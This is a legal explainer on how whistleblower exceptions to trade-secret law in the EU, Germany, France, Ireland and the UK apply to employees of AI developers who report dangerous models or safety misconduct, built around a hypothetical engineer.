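# Whistleblower exceptions to trade-secret protection in EU and UK law, and how they apply to AI employees

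## Trade secrets, confidential information and whistleblowing

Trade-secret law lets a business sue people who take, use or pass on its valuable confidential information. Whistleblower exceptions limit that power when a disclosure reveals wrongdoing. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer has access to an unpublished evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do) showing that the company's next model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software with almost no human help. Her managers know the result and plan to release the model on schedule. She wants to tell the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, but her contract forbids her to share company information with outsiders.

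In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their objections that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of law-breaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, for example, that a developer may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. Both works concern American law. Some European rules are broader and others are just as narrow, so an employee needs to know which one she is relying on.

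### What counts as a trade secret

The EU rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive. Under Article 2(1), information is a trade secret only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is secret: people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
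- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to keep it secret.

Recital 14, part of the explanatory preamble, excludes trivial information and the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work from the definition of a trade secret. A trade secret's value can be potential, and information can have value where its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests.

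Much confidential information falls outside this definition. Sandeen and Mylly (2020) conclude in *Trade Secrets and the Right to Information* that anyone may disclose such information unless another law or legal principle restricts them. An employee's contract usually imposes such a restriction.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, are the easiest case for trade-secret protection. A competitor who obtained them could run the model without paying to train it. Copyright in weights is doubtful, so companies protect them mainly through secrecy and contract, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in the EU chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). A developer that publishes its weights for download gives up trade-secret protection for them.

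Unpublished training methods will usually qualify as trade secrets too. The law firm Osborne Clarke counts training methodologies and fine-tuning techniques among the critical competitive advantages of AI companies. Training data is less certain. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that only a limited subset of the information behind AI systems is likely to meet the definition of a trade secret. Web collections such as Common Crawl are open to anyone in the field, but a developer's recipe for selecting sources may qualify, as may a privately compiled dataset such as a set of annotated medical images. What an engineer has learned about training models in general is her own skill, which she may use in any other job.

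Evaluation results are harder to classify. Sidley Austin lists evaluation data among the things that may qualify as trade secrets, and an article on the legal publishing site Mondaq adds evaluation frameworks. A framework, meaning the test questions and the scoring method, is obviously valuable to a rival. But a single finding that the model can break into hospital systems is valuable to the company largely because keeping it secret avoids trouble. Recital 14 looks wide enough to cover such a finding. German practice supports this reading. In the German chapter of Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), the law firm SZA Schilling, Zutt & Anschütz writes that "negative information", such as production problems or an imminent insolvency, can be a trade secret. A court could still hold that escaping criticism is not commercial value under Article 2(1), but an employee would be safer assuming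 that the result qualifies and that she needs an exception.

German lawyers disagree about whether trade-secret law protects information about illegal conduct at all. Brockhaus (2020), in *Das Geschäftsgeheimnisgesetz*, argues that it does not, because the law would contradict itself if it forbade conduct and also protected its concealment. He acknowledges that the prevailing view under the earlier German statute was probably the opposite, and that hiding a breach is not necessarily itself a breach. SZA would treat the information as a trade secret but permit its disclosure where an overriding public interest requires it, so the employee needs an exception only on SZA's view. Neither view helps the hospital-software engineer much, since a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law.

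An incident log entry that shows exactly how an attacker got past a safeguard probably qualifies as a trade secret, but the fact that a service failed does not if every customer noticed. The log as a whole may still qualify, because Article 2(1) extends to a body of information whose separate parts are public. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) gives the example of a customer database that a company assembles from public sources. An employee who hands over one relevant entry is therefore in a better position than one who copies the entire log.

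Records of internal safety disagreements have the weakest claim to trade-secret protection. Two senior researchers' opinion that a launch is premature, for example, seems unlikely to have commercial value to a competitor. But a memo recording that opinion may quote unreleased results or a launch date, and those passages may qualify even if the surrounding argument does not.

Marking information "confidential" does not by itself make it a trade secret. Margoni and King, citing a litigation survey by the EU's intellectual property office, report that courts in several member states routinely reject claims that "all company information" is a trade secret. The holder must also have protected the information in practice. Koneberg (2026) describes a July 2025 ruling in which a German regional labour court held that more valuable secrets need more effective protection. Under that standard, an AI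 developer that restricts access to its weights but posts evaluation results in a chat channel open to all staff could find it harder to claim those results as trade secrets.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position on blanket secrecy in February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain an automated credit decision. The Court held that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests case by case. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, sees the ruling as part of a wider shift towards transparency. That may be right, but the ruling concerned a person's right to information under data protection law and does not permit insiders to pass on documents.

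Gauci also distinguishes between two acts that are often both called "disclosure". An external report goes to a public authority designated to receive it, while a public disclosure makes the information available to everyone, for example through a journalist, and generally ends its secrecy permanently. The AI Office can receive a trade secret without ending its secrecy, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets except in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. The difference affects how much harm the company can claim, but it does not decide whether the employee is liable. Under Article 4(3) of the Directive, an employee who breaches a duty of confidentiality by disclosing a trade secret only to a regulator still acts unlawfully, unless an exception or another rule of law permits the disclosure.

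### Suing, punishing and prosecuting

If an employee discloses a secret, its holder can sue them, their employer can discipline them, and the state can charge them with an offence. Different laws govern these consequences, so an employee who is protected from one may still face another.

If an engineer reveals that her company skipped a step in its own safety policy, and no law required that step, a court may well reject the company's trade-secret claim, because the exception in Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive covers misconduct as well as illegality. But Article 5 blocks only the remedies that the Directive provides, such as damages and injunctions (court orders to stop). It does not prevent the company from dismissing her. The Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, protects people from dismissal for reporting breaches of EU law in listed areas, but she has reported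 no such breach.

If she resigned before speaking, her former employer could no longer dismiss or demote her, but it could still sue, because duties of confidence often outlast the job. If she had worked on classified government tests, a prosecutor could also charge her. Departing employees can face financial penalties too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

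An employee who cannot be prosecuted for disclosing a trade secret may still face civil liability and discipline. In Germany, infringing a trade secret carries up to three years in prison, or up to five in aggravated cases, but SZA's chapter for Chambers explains that the offender must act deliberately and from a listed motive: competition, self-interest, a third party's benefit or an intention to harm the business. An engineer in Munich who uploads a confidential training script to a public website by mistake therefore commits no such offence. The company can still discipline her, and it can obtain an injunction because civil liability for breaching a confidentiality duty does not depend on fault.

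A non-disclosure agreement adds a contractual promise of confidentiality, which can cover information that is not a trade secret. It also helps the company show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, but it cannot make information a trade secret if it does not meet the Article 2(1) definition. Both EU and UK law limit the use of these agreements against whistleblowers.

### Directives, national law and the position of the UK

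A directive is an EU law that sets a result member states must achieve by a deadline but lets them choose how. Passing the national law that achieves the result is called transposition. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer, so an employee in Munich relies on the German statute. However, national courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

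Member states had to transpose the Trade Secrets Directive by June 2018. Dubey describes it as minimum harmonisation, meaning that a state may give trade-secret holders more protection than the Directive requires if it respects certain core provisions. Article 5 is one of these, so a national parliament may not strengthen companies' rights by cutting back the exceptions. National wording still varies. Germany added a legitimate interest in confidentiality to the conditions in its definition of a trade secret, though SZA doubts that this has much effect, since a state may not protect less than the Directive demands. The German whistleblowing exception, quoted by the law firm Buse, depends on whether a disclosure is "suitable" to protect the general public interest, whereas the test in Article 5(b) is the employee's purpose. The Directive does not harmonise criminal penalties.

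Member states have done worse at transposing the Whistleblower Directive. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026), all 27 had passed transposing laws by April 2026, but none could yet be considered fully compliant. The network's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* notes that some countries protect workers from retaliation only if they first report internally, although the Directive leaves that choice to the worker. A summary on the legal publishing site JD Supra says the Commission's review also found weaknesses in the exemptions from liability, which an employee facing a trade-secret claim would need.

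It can be unclear which country's law applies. The Trade Secrets Directive leaves this to other EU rules, and SZA reports three competing German views of how those rules treat trade secrets. Depending on the view and the facts, the governing law may be the law of the country where the holder suffers the damage, where the disclosure affects the market, or where the disclosure took place. For a developer with offices in several countries, these may be three different countries.

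*The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018* transposed the Trade Secrets Directive into UK law while the UK was still a member state. The Regulations use the Directive's three-part definition of a trade secret. Under regulation 3, disclosing a trade secret is unlawful where it amounts to a breach of confidence, the civil wrong of misusing information received under a duty to keep it secret. The Regulations do not reproduce Article 5, which sets out the exceptions. According to the explanatory note, reproduced by the law reporting body ICLR, this is because existing UK law, chiefly the law of confidence, already implemented the chapter of the Directive containing that article.

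EU law ceased to apply in the UK at the end of 2020. The Regulations remain in force, but new judgments of the EU's Court of Justice no longer bind UK courts, and the UK never had to transpose the Whistleblower Directive. An engineer in London therefore cannot plead Article 5(b) directly. She relies on the public interest defence, under which a duty of confidence gives way to a stronger public interest in disclosure, and on the employment protections in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Article 5 still has some effect through regulation 3(2), which allows a holder the wider remedies of a confidence action only where those remedies comply with the Directive's safeguards. The UK also has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, as its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models but has no regulatory powers.

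### The tests in order

In an EU member state:

1. Does the information meet the three-part definition of a trade secret?
2. If it does, does the national version of Article 5(b) excuse the disclosure?
3. Does the national law transposing the Whistleblower Directive protect the employee, given the breach she reported and the route she chose?
4. Does the right to freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights protect her where those rules leave doubt?
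5. Does any criminal or national security law forbid the disclosure regardless?

In the UK:

1. Did the employee owe a duty of confidence over this information?
2. Does the public interest in disclosing it to this recipient outweigh that duty, taking the Convention right into account?
3. Did she make a protected disclosure under Part IVA, so that her employer may not punish her for it?
4. Does official secrets or national security law make the disclosure a crime?

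## Testing a disclosure against Article 5(b)

Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive can defeat a company's claim against an employee for disclosing a trade secret, even if the company proves everything Article 4 requires. Member states must ensure that a court dismisses the claim if the employee acquired, used or disclosed the secret "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The wording does not distinguish between telling a regulator and telling a newspaper, or require the employee to complain to her managers first.

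### How the exception came to be so broad

The European Commission proposed a narrower exception in November 2013. *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Protection in the European Union* (Abazi 2016) quotes the original text, which protected an employee only if she revealed misconduct by the company suing her, needed to disclose the secret to reveal it, and acted in the public interest. The European Parliament pushed for wider exceptions, and the text that negotiators agreed on in December 2015 no longer required that the disclosure be necessary or that the misconduct be the company's own.

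The second change could matter a good deal to AI staff. Suppose an engineer learns from her employer's secret usage logs that a customer is running an illegal surveillance service on the employer's model. If she disclosed this and her employer sued her, she would have a defence under the final text. She would have had none under the 2013 text, because the wrongdoing was the customer's and not her employer's.

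German business groups thought the compromise went too far. In BDI/BDA's *Trade secrets* (2016), the country's main industry and employers' associations called the protection of informants "unduly strong" and its basic orientation dubious. They gave few reasons, but some can be found in the Directive itself. According to Recital 26, a holder can never recover a secret once it is public. Yet Article 5(b) lets a single employee destroy the secret based on her own view of the public interest. If she meets its conditions, the court cannot award the company even partial compensation under the Directive.

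Abazi argues that the protection is too weak. Companies first decide what counts as secret, so they can claim too much. The wording seems to leave out wrongdoing that an employee expects but that has not yet happened, as well as troubling conduct that is legal, such as setting up the offshore companies exposed in the Panama Papers. The employee has to prove her case against a much richer opponent. Nobody has defined the "general public interest" either. Abazi borrows an example from the legal scholar Tanya Aplin, a 2007 English case in which a newspaper wanted to report that a chief executive had used company resources for private purposes and shared confidential information with his partner. It is hard to say whether such a report protects the general public interest or only satisfies public curiosity.

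Both complaints are partly justified. An employee who satisfies Article 5(b) is completely immune from the trade-secret claim, as BDI/BDA feared, but she often cannot tell in advance whether she will satisfy it.

### What she may take and whom she may tell

Article 5(b) covers acquisition as well as disclosure, so it can excuse unauthorised copying of files, which Article 4(2) treats as unlawful in itself. An engineer who downloads an evaluation report without permission and sends it to the AI Office can rely on the exception for both acts.

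The information a whistleblower takes must still be linked to the wrongdoing she reveals. Under Recital 20, trade-secret protection gives way "insofar as directly relevant misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity is revealed". A recital only guides interpretation, but this one restores part of the necessity condition that the negotiators dropped. Brockhaus's example is someone who reports a carmaker for fitting illegal devices that switch off emission controls. To prove it, she will probably have to reveal parts of the engine design that are lawful and secret. Similarly, an engineer who reports that managers falsified a safety test may need to hand over the scoring method. She does not need to hand over the model's weights, and a court would struggle to find that publishing them revealed the falsified test.

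German lawyers disagree about whether an employee must first raise the problem inside the company. In dismissal cases, the Federal Labour Court has generally expected employees to do so, except where the crime is serious, the employer committed it, or an internal complaint would be useless. Several commentators want courts to apply the same approach to trade-secret claims by reading a proportionality test into the German exception. Otherwise, they argue, every employee could go straight to the press.

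Brockhaus replies that the exception contains no proportionality test. The Directive expressly requires proportionality in other articles, including those on injunctions, and the EU legislature could have required it in Article 5 too. He would allow some balancing where an employee goes public and has to rely on the vaguer parts of the German exception, but none where she reveals wrongdoing under the German version of Article 5(b). His reading fits the text better. But it does not help an employee in a dispute over dismissal, because the German Trade Secrets Act does not affect rights and duties under the employment contract.

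### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Article 5(b) lists misconduct and wrongdoing alongside illegal activity, and the first two terms would add nothing if they covered only illegal acts. The German government took this view when it transposed the Directive, writing in its explanatory memorandum, which Brockhaus quotes, that the German term for "other misconduct" covers unethical activities that do not necessarily break the law. The memorandum mentions child labour and unhealthy or polluting production in countries that permit them, and notes that the public often regards systematic, dishonest tax avoidance as unethical.

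Other German writers read the provision the same way. *Immer noch lückenhaft*, a commentary on Germany's draft whistleblower law, and Falter, in a statement to the German parliament for the campaign group Whistleblower-Netzwerk, criticised the draft for not covering serious but lawful abuses, although the Trade Secrets Act did. Falter pointed out that the draft would not have protected a German Edward Snowden, since most of what he revealed was not illegal.

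Abazi's doubt about the Panama Papers therefore looks too pessimistic, at least in Germany. But the German memorandum does not bind courts in other member states, and some German commentators find the term too vague to apply. Brockhaus partly shares this concern because an employee's criminal liability also depends on the exception, and criminal law is supposed to be precise.

Evidence that a model is dangerous is not in itself evidence of misconduct. If the hospital-software engineer's managers respond to her test result by delaying the release and fixing the problem, they have behaved well, and an employee who leaks the result has revealed no misconduct. Misconduct becomes arguable if they decide to release the model on schedule without safeguards, or tell hospitals that it is harmless. She would do better to disclose evidence of that conduct along with the result.

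The engineer's case is strongest if the company has broken a standard that it accepted. German law treats a breach of professional norms as misconduct, and Brockhaus suggests that this could include breaches of the country's corporate governance code, which is not a statute. By analogy, if a developer publishes a safety policy and then secretly ignores it, a court could judge its conduct against that policy. Without such a standard, the engineer has to argue that no responsible developer would have released the model, and the company will find experts who disagree.

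Timing is also a problem, because the engineer wants to speak before the release. On Abazi's reading, the exception may not cover wrongdoing that is only likely. German and French law are more helpful to her. A German parliamentary committee wrote that the exception covers disclosures made to avert dangers to public interests, as well as disclosures of actual violations. The French exception expressly includes use of the whistleblowing right defined in a 2016 law. That definition, as rewritten by the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022), covers information about a threat to the general interest. In other countries, she can argue that deciding to release a model known to be dangerous is already misconduct, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

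### Whether evidence of wrongdoing can be a trade secret

If Brockhaus is right that evidence of illegal conduct can never be a trade secret, an employee's reasons for disclosing it do not matter. Besides arguing that the law should not contradict itself, he notes that German law refuses patents for inventions whose exploitation would offend public order, so it would be odd to protect secrets that do the same. He also cites the legal scholar Christian Alexander, who argues that if such evidence were protected, a company could claim damages for the losses it suffers when its own offences come to light.

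Opponents answer that such information clearly has commercial value, since its exposure can bring fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Brockhaus accepts that this is arguable, and then relies on the requirement of a legitimate interest in secrecy, which Germany added to its definition of a trade secret. Ansgar Ohly, another German scholar, thinks this requirement is either unnecessary or contrary to the Directive, and that courts should presume a legitimate interest whenever the other requirements are met.

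Another objection is that Article 5(b) would be pointless if evidence of illegality were never secret. Brockhaus's carmaker example answers this well, because the employee still needs the exception for the lawful engine design. The example shows that his view is consistent with the Directive, but not that the Directive requires it. An employee should therefore prepare to satisfy Article 5(b) and keep the argument that evidence of illegality is never secret as a fallback.

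### The employee's purpose

Article 5(b) requires that the employee "acted for the purpose of protecting the general public interest". Purpose can differ from motive. An employee who is furious with her manager may still be trying to stop a dangerous release, and her anger may only explain why she was willing to take the risk of disclosure. Dubey reads the condition as excluding disclosures motivated by personal gain or malice, but that doesn't settle cases where an employee acts from both malice and public spirit. Recital 20 does not mention motive, and national parliaments have handled the question quite differently.

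**Germany** does not require an intention to protect the public interest. The government's draft did, so that employees could not use secrets as leverage or reveal them in revenge. Experts at the parliamentary hearing objected that courts should not examine people's convictions. One also criticised the German translation of the Directive, which uses "Absicht" (intention) although "Zweck" (aim) is closer to the English "purpose". Another noted that the French text suggests a test of the employee's state of mind. Parliament deleted the requirement, and under section 5 of the Trade Secrets Act the conduct need only be suited to protecting the general public interest.

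Brockhaus and Ohly both consider the deletion compatible with the Directive. Relying on it still carries some risk, because member states cannot give trade-secret holders less protection than the Directive requires, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that Article 5(b) requires a public-spirited purpose.

**France**, by contrast, added a good-faith condition. Article L.151-8 of the Commercial Code, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L151-8*, protects someone who reveals wrongdoing in order to protect the general interest "et de bonne foi" (and in good faith). Two members of the National Assembly, Peu and Bello (2018), tried unsuccessfully to remove those words in *Amendement n° CL29*, arguing that the bill favoured companies' economic interests over whistleblowers. Since states may not narrow the exceptions in Article 5, a French employee could argue that the courts must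 not use the good-faith condition to exclude anyone whom 5(b) protects.

**Ireland** copied Article 5 almost word for word into regulation 6 of its *European Union (Protection of Trade Secrets) Regulations 2018*. The regulations also amended the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, which protects Irish whistleblowers from dismissal and other penalties. The Act had made a worker's motivation irrelevant, but under a new section 5(7A), a worker accused of unlawfully disclosing a trade secret kept the Act's protection only if she had acted to protect the general public interest.

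*Whistle-blowers cannot disclose trade secrets except in public interest*, in the Law Society Gazette, reports the view of lawyers at Mason Hayes & Curran that most workers would probably fail this test, because whistleblowers often also have a grievance against an employer or colleague. That seems too pessimistic, since the section did not require protecting the public to be the worker's only purpose. Ireland revised the 2014 Act in 2022 to transpose the Whistleblower Directive, so an employee must check the current text of section 5 before relying on the 2018 wording. Regulation 6 is a separate rule that governs the company's trade-secret claim.

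The differences matter most to an employee with mixed motives. Suppose an engineer's manager has blocked her promotion. She then discovers that he told a hospital a model had passed a security test it had failed, and she sends the test report to a regulator. In messages to a friend, she writes that patients could be hurt and that she cannot wait to see him sacked. The company sues her and produces the messages.

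In Munich, the messages should not affect whether the exception applies. Sending the report is suited to protecting patients, and on Brockhaus's reading she would have a defence even if she had acted purely out of revenge.

In Paris the result may depend on how the court interprets good faith. If it means an honest belief that the information is true, she succeeds, provided the court accepts that she was also trying to protect patients. If it means acting without ill will, she may fail. Being paid for the disclosure would also count against her, because the 2022 definition of a whistleblower excludes anyone who receives direct financial reward for it.

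A Dublin court would have to decide whether she acted for the purpose of protecting the public. Her remark about patients is evidence that she did, and her remark about her manager is evidence for the company. Regulation 6 does not specify whether one genuine public purpose is enough or must outweigh the others. Under the 2018 version of section 5(7A), the answer could also have decided whether Irish employment law protected her from dismissal.

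### Honest mistakes

Employees often know only some of the facts. An engineer who finds a failed safety test and a release date may conclude that her managers are hiding the failure, when another team has already fixed the fault. If she discloses the test, she reveals no misconduct, so the wording of Article 5(b) does not protect her.

Under Recital 20, the Directive should not prevent a court from making an exception for a person who "had every reason to believe in good faith" that she met the criteria. National courts may therefore excuse a mistake but do not have to, and "every reason" is a demanding standard. An engineer who could easily have asked the other team about the fault, without risk to herself, will find it harder to meet.

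The rules on remedies also limit the consequences of a mistake. Under Article 14, a court must award damages only if the person knew or ought to have known that she was acting unlawfully, and a state may limit employees' liability for damages when they act without intent. Article 12, on injunctions, has no similar condition. A court could therefore order the mistaken engineer to stop disclosing the test and return the documents, while awarding the company little or no money. According to Brockhaus, if she were prosecuted in Germany, she would lack the intent required for the offence if she mistakenly believed in facts that would satisfy the exception.

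### Raising the defence in court

The Directive does not specify who must prove the elements of Article 5(b). Abazi assumes that the employee must prove both the wrongdoing and her purpose, and calls this the most worrying feature of the provision. The Irish regulations support this reading, since a court dismisses the claim only where "it is satisfied" that the exception applies.

In Germany, the burden of proof may instead fall on the company. The government's draft treated the exceptions as justifications for conduct that the law otherwise forbids. Critics feared that this would deter journalists, who would have to break the law and then justify it, so parliament redrafted the exceptions as limits on what the law forbids. Brockhaus concludes that the company must therefore prove that no legitimate interest supported the disclosure. Because this is one scholar's reading, an employee in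 Germany should still collect evidence as if she had to prove her case. A dated note of her concerns, written before any dispute began, would help show her purpose in any of these countries.

The first hearing may come quickly, because Article 10 lets a company ask for an interim order forbidding further disclosure until the court decides the case. Article 11 allows the court to demand reasonably available evidence that a trade secret exists, that the company holds it, and that someone is disclosing it unlawfully or is about to. The court must also consider the circumstances, including the value of the secret, the employee's conduct, the public interest and fundamental rights. Since Article 5 applies to all the measures in the Directive, the employee can raise 5(b) at this hearing without waiting for the trial.

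An interim order can stop the engineer from sending more documents or speaking to a journalist, but it cannot undo a report that the AI Office has already received. A court can impose repeated fines if she disobeys. The order may keep the public uninformed until after a model's release.

If a company obtains an order but does not start full proceedings in time, the employee can have the order lifted. The court may set the deadline, and otherwise it is 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer. The court may also require the company to deposit security before the order takes effect. If the court later finds that there was no unlawful disclosure, it can make the company compensate the employee for any harm the order caused.

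Article 9 lets courts keep parts of the case secret by restricting access to documents and hearings and publishing a redacted judgment. At least one individual from each side must have full access along with the lawyers, so the company cannot hide its evidence from the employee. But even if she wins, she may not disclose confidential material that she learns only through the lawsuit, unless the court finds that it was never a trade secret or unless it later becomes generally known.

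If the defence succeeds, the court must dismiss the whole trade-secret claim. A claim for breach of contract may still proceed, because recital 39 leaves contract law unaffected. If the defence fails, the public interest can still limit the company's remedies. Before granting a final injunction, the court must weigh much the same circumstances as at the interim stage, and it may decide that a narrow order is enough.

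Companies sometimes sue to intimidate people rather than to protect secrets. Article 7 requires member states to let courts act against a company that brings a manifestly unfounded claim abusively or in bad faith. The measures can include damages for the employee, sanctions on the company and publication of the decision. Ireland adopted this rule almost unchanged. In France, journalists and whistleblowers feared lawsuits designed to silence them, so in 2018 the member steering the bill through committee at the Assemblée nationale proposed a special civil fine with a raised ceiling. The Commercial Code now contains such a rule.

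These sanctions will probably be rare in whistleblower cases. The employee has to show both that the claim was hopeless and that the company acted in bad faith. As long as the meaning of "misconduct" remains so unsettled, a company can usually say that its claim was arguable.

### The other exceptions in Article 5

An employee who cannot satisfy Article 5(b) may be able to use one of the exceptions beside it:

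- **Article 5(a)** covers the exercise of freedom of expression and information. It is the natural defence for a journalist, but employees can use it too, and it does not require misconduct. Courts decide such cases by weighing the competing interests, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Halet v Luxembourg*. Brockhaus advises looking at the German version of 5(b) first because the outcome of this weighing is so hard to predict.
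- **Article 5(c)** covers disclosure to workers' representatives, such as a works council, where they need the information to do their job. The employee need not show any wrongdoing.
- **Article 5(d)** covers disclosure for the purpose of protecting a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law. An employee who shows a secret document to her lawyer in order to defend herself would be a simple example.

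Article 5(d) could also help where a model is dangerous but nobody has misbehaved. Recital 21 says trade-secret remedies should not jeopardise public safety, so the engineer could argue that warning hospitals protects an interest the law recognises. The argument is untested, and it would probably work better for a report to a regulator than for a leak to the press, because a leak might help attackers as much as hospitals.

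Separately, Article 3(2) treats a disclosure as lawful from the start if EU or national law allows it. Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive confirms that this includes disclosing trade secrets in a report that meets that directive's conditions.

### Rulings on Article 5(b)

Employees have very little case law to guide them. The Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 5(b), and national judgments that apply it to a whistleblower are hard to find. Dubey's review of the Court's trade-secret decisions covers a public procurement case, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling on automated credit decisions, and disputes over access to documents held by the European Medicines Agency. None concerned an employee who had revealed wrongdoing. Members of both houses of the French parliament challenged the French trade-secrets law before the country's constitutional court, the Conseil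 constitutionnel (2018), but the court reviewed the statute before it took effect and did not consider a particular disclosure.

The litigation survey by the EU's intellectual property office helps employees mainly on the definition of a trade secret.

The shortage of rulings leaves the main questions open, including whether lawful conduct can count as misconduct outside Germany and how much a bad motive matters. It is not evidence that the exception works badly, because companies may be reluctant to bring cases that would publicise their own misconduct, and a dispute with a whistleblower often becomes a dispute about dismissal, which other laws govern.

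The Commission had until 9 June 2026 to evaluate the Directive's impact and report to the European Parliament and Council. It seems to have missed that date, since Dubey's thesis, published on 14 August 2026, describes the evaluation as still to come.

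## Using the Whistleblower Directive

An employee who reports a breach of EU law may not need Article 5(b). Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), makes disclosing a trade secret lawful if she meets the Directive's conditions. Those conditions restrict what she may report and to whom more tightly than Article 5(b) does, but her motive does not matter, and she keeps her protection if she makes an honest mistake.

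Suppose the hospital-software engineer learns that her managers have assured a national regulator that the model cannot attack hospital systems, although her test shows that it can. The release is six weeks away. Assume that this deception breaches an EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists.

### Lawful rather than excused

The first part of Article 21(7) lets a person who has reported a breach ask a court to dismiss any lawsuit over the report, whether the claim concerns trade secrets, copyright, defamation, data protection or employment law. The second part covers only trade secrets. It treats the disclosure as lawful under Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive, which permits any disclosure that EU or national law requires or allows, so the company has no unlawful act to sue over.

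Article 5(b) never makes a disclosure lawful, which can expose whoever receives the secret to a lawsuit. Under Article 4(4) of the Trade Secrets Directive, a person who obtains a trade secret acts unlawfully if they knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully. This rule does not apply to a journalist whose source made a lawful disclosure. But if Article 5(b) only excuses the source, the company can argue that the disclosure was still unlawful and sue the journalist, who would need a separate exception, probably freedom of expression under Article 5(a).

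Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive protects the engineer from liability "of any kind" for the report, including the contract claim that Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive leaves open. Article 19 of the Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation such as dismissal, demotion, bad references and blacklisting.

Recital 98 of the Whistleblower Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/1937) describes it and the Trade Secrets Directive as complementary. An employee who discloses a trade secret gets the Whistleblower Directive's protection only if she meets its conditions. The remedies and exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive still apply to disclosures "falling outside the scope" of the Whistleblower Directive.

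A company could use that phrase against an engineer who takes a covered breach straight to a newspaper without meeting the conditions for going public. It could argue that her disclosure is within the Whistleblower Directive's scope, so she cannot rely on Article 5(b). This argument looks weak, because Article 5(b) contains no such restriction and a recital cannot add one. Article 25(2) of the Whistleblower Directive also forbids states to use its transposition as a reason for reducing existing protection. She should plead both defences.

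### Who can use the Directive

Article 4 covers people of any nationality, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. It also covers people who have left the organisation and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. An outside specialist whom a developer hired to attack its model and a researcher who resigned last year can therefore both use the Directive.

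The person must have learned the information through work. A customer who finds a dangerous flaw while using a chatbot does not qualify, because the Directive exists to protect people whose livelihood depends on those they report. The breach may be at another organisation that the person deals with through work, such as a customer of the developer.

The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation, and "facilitators", who help with the report in confidence. If a colleague helps the engineer find the relevant test records, the developer must not punish the colleague for it.

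### Believing the information is true

Under Article 6, the engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. If she is mistaken, for example because another team had corrected the statement to the regulator the day before, she is still protected as long as her belief was reasonable. Under Article 5(b), she could lose the defence for the same mistake.

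Her motive is irrelevant, according to recital 32, so hostile messages about a manager would not cost her this protection.

She can also report an attempt to conceal a breach, or a breach that has not happened yet but is "very likely to occur". Reasonable suspicion is enough, but recital 43 excludes unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public.

These rules affect how much evidence she should include. If she writes only that the model "can hack hospitals", the company may accuse her of exaggerating. Her belief is easier to defend if she includes a page from the evaluation showing how often and under what conditions the attacks succeeded. She should also include any later test she knows of that suggests otherwise, since states must penalise people who knowingly report false information. She should name the rule she believes her managers broke and explain why, to show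 that she reasonably thought the matter was within the Directive's scope.

Before she reports, she can get free, independent advice, which Article 20 requires states to provide. Under recital 89, that advice should cover whether the information is within scope and which channel to use. She can usually describe the problem to an adviser without revealing any technical details.

### Choosing where to report

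The engineer may report inside the company first or go directly to an authority, even though Article 7 requires states to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. In her case, the managers responsible for the breach may also control the evidence, which recital 62 gives as an example of when an authority is better placed to act.

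**Internal reports.** Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, they must give the whistleblower feedback that explains what they have done or plan to do, and why. If they send no acknowledgement, the three months run from the end of the seven days.

Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports. Some states wrongly let larger corporate groups rely on a single group-wide channel, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024). This could affect AI developers with European subsidiaries. For example, a Munich subsidiary with 300 staff should have its own channel, and an address at its parent company's California headquarters is not enough.

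An internal report carries the least risk for a trade secret, because the company already has the information. The engineer can often just say where the evaluation is stored. She should use the official channel even if she has already complained to her manager. The law firm Heuking (2026) describes a ruling by the labour court in Hamm, Germany, that allegations made in a personnel meeting had no protection because the employee had not used a reporting channel. The ruling seems harsh, since Article 5 defines internal reporting as any oral or written communication within the organisation. But Article 7 refers specifically to reporting through channels, so other courts may agree with the Hamm court.

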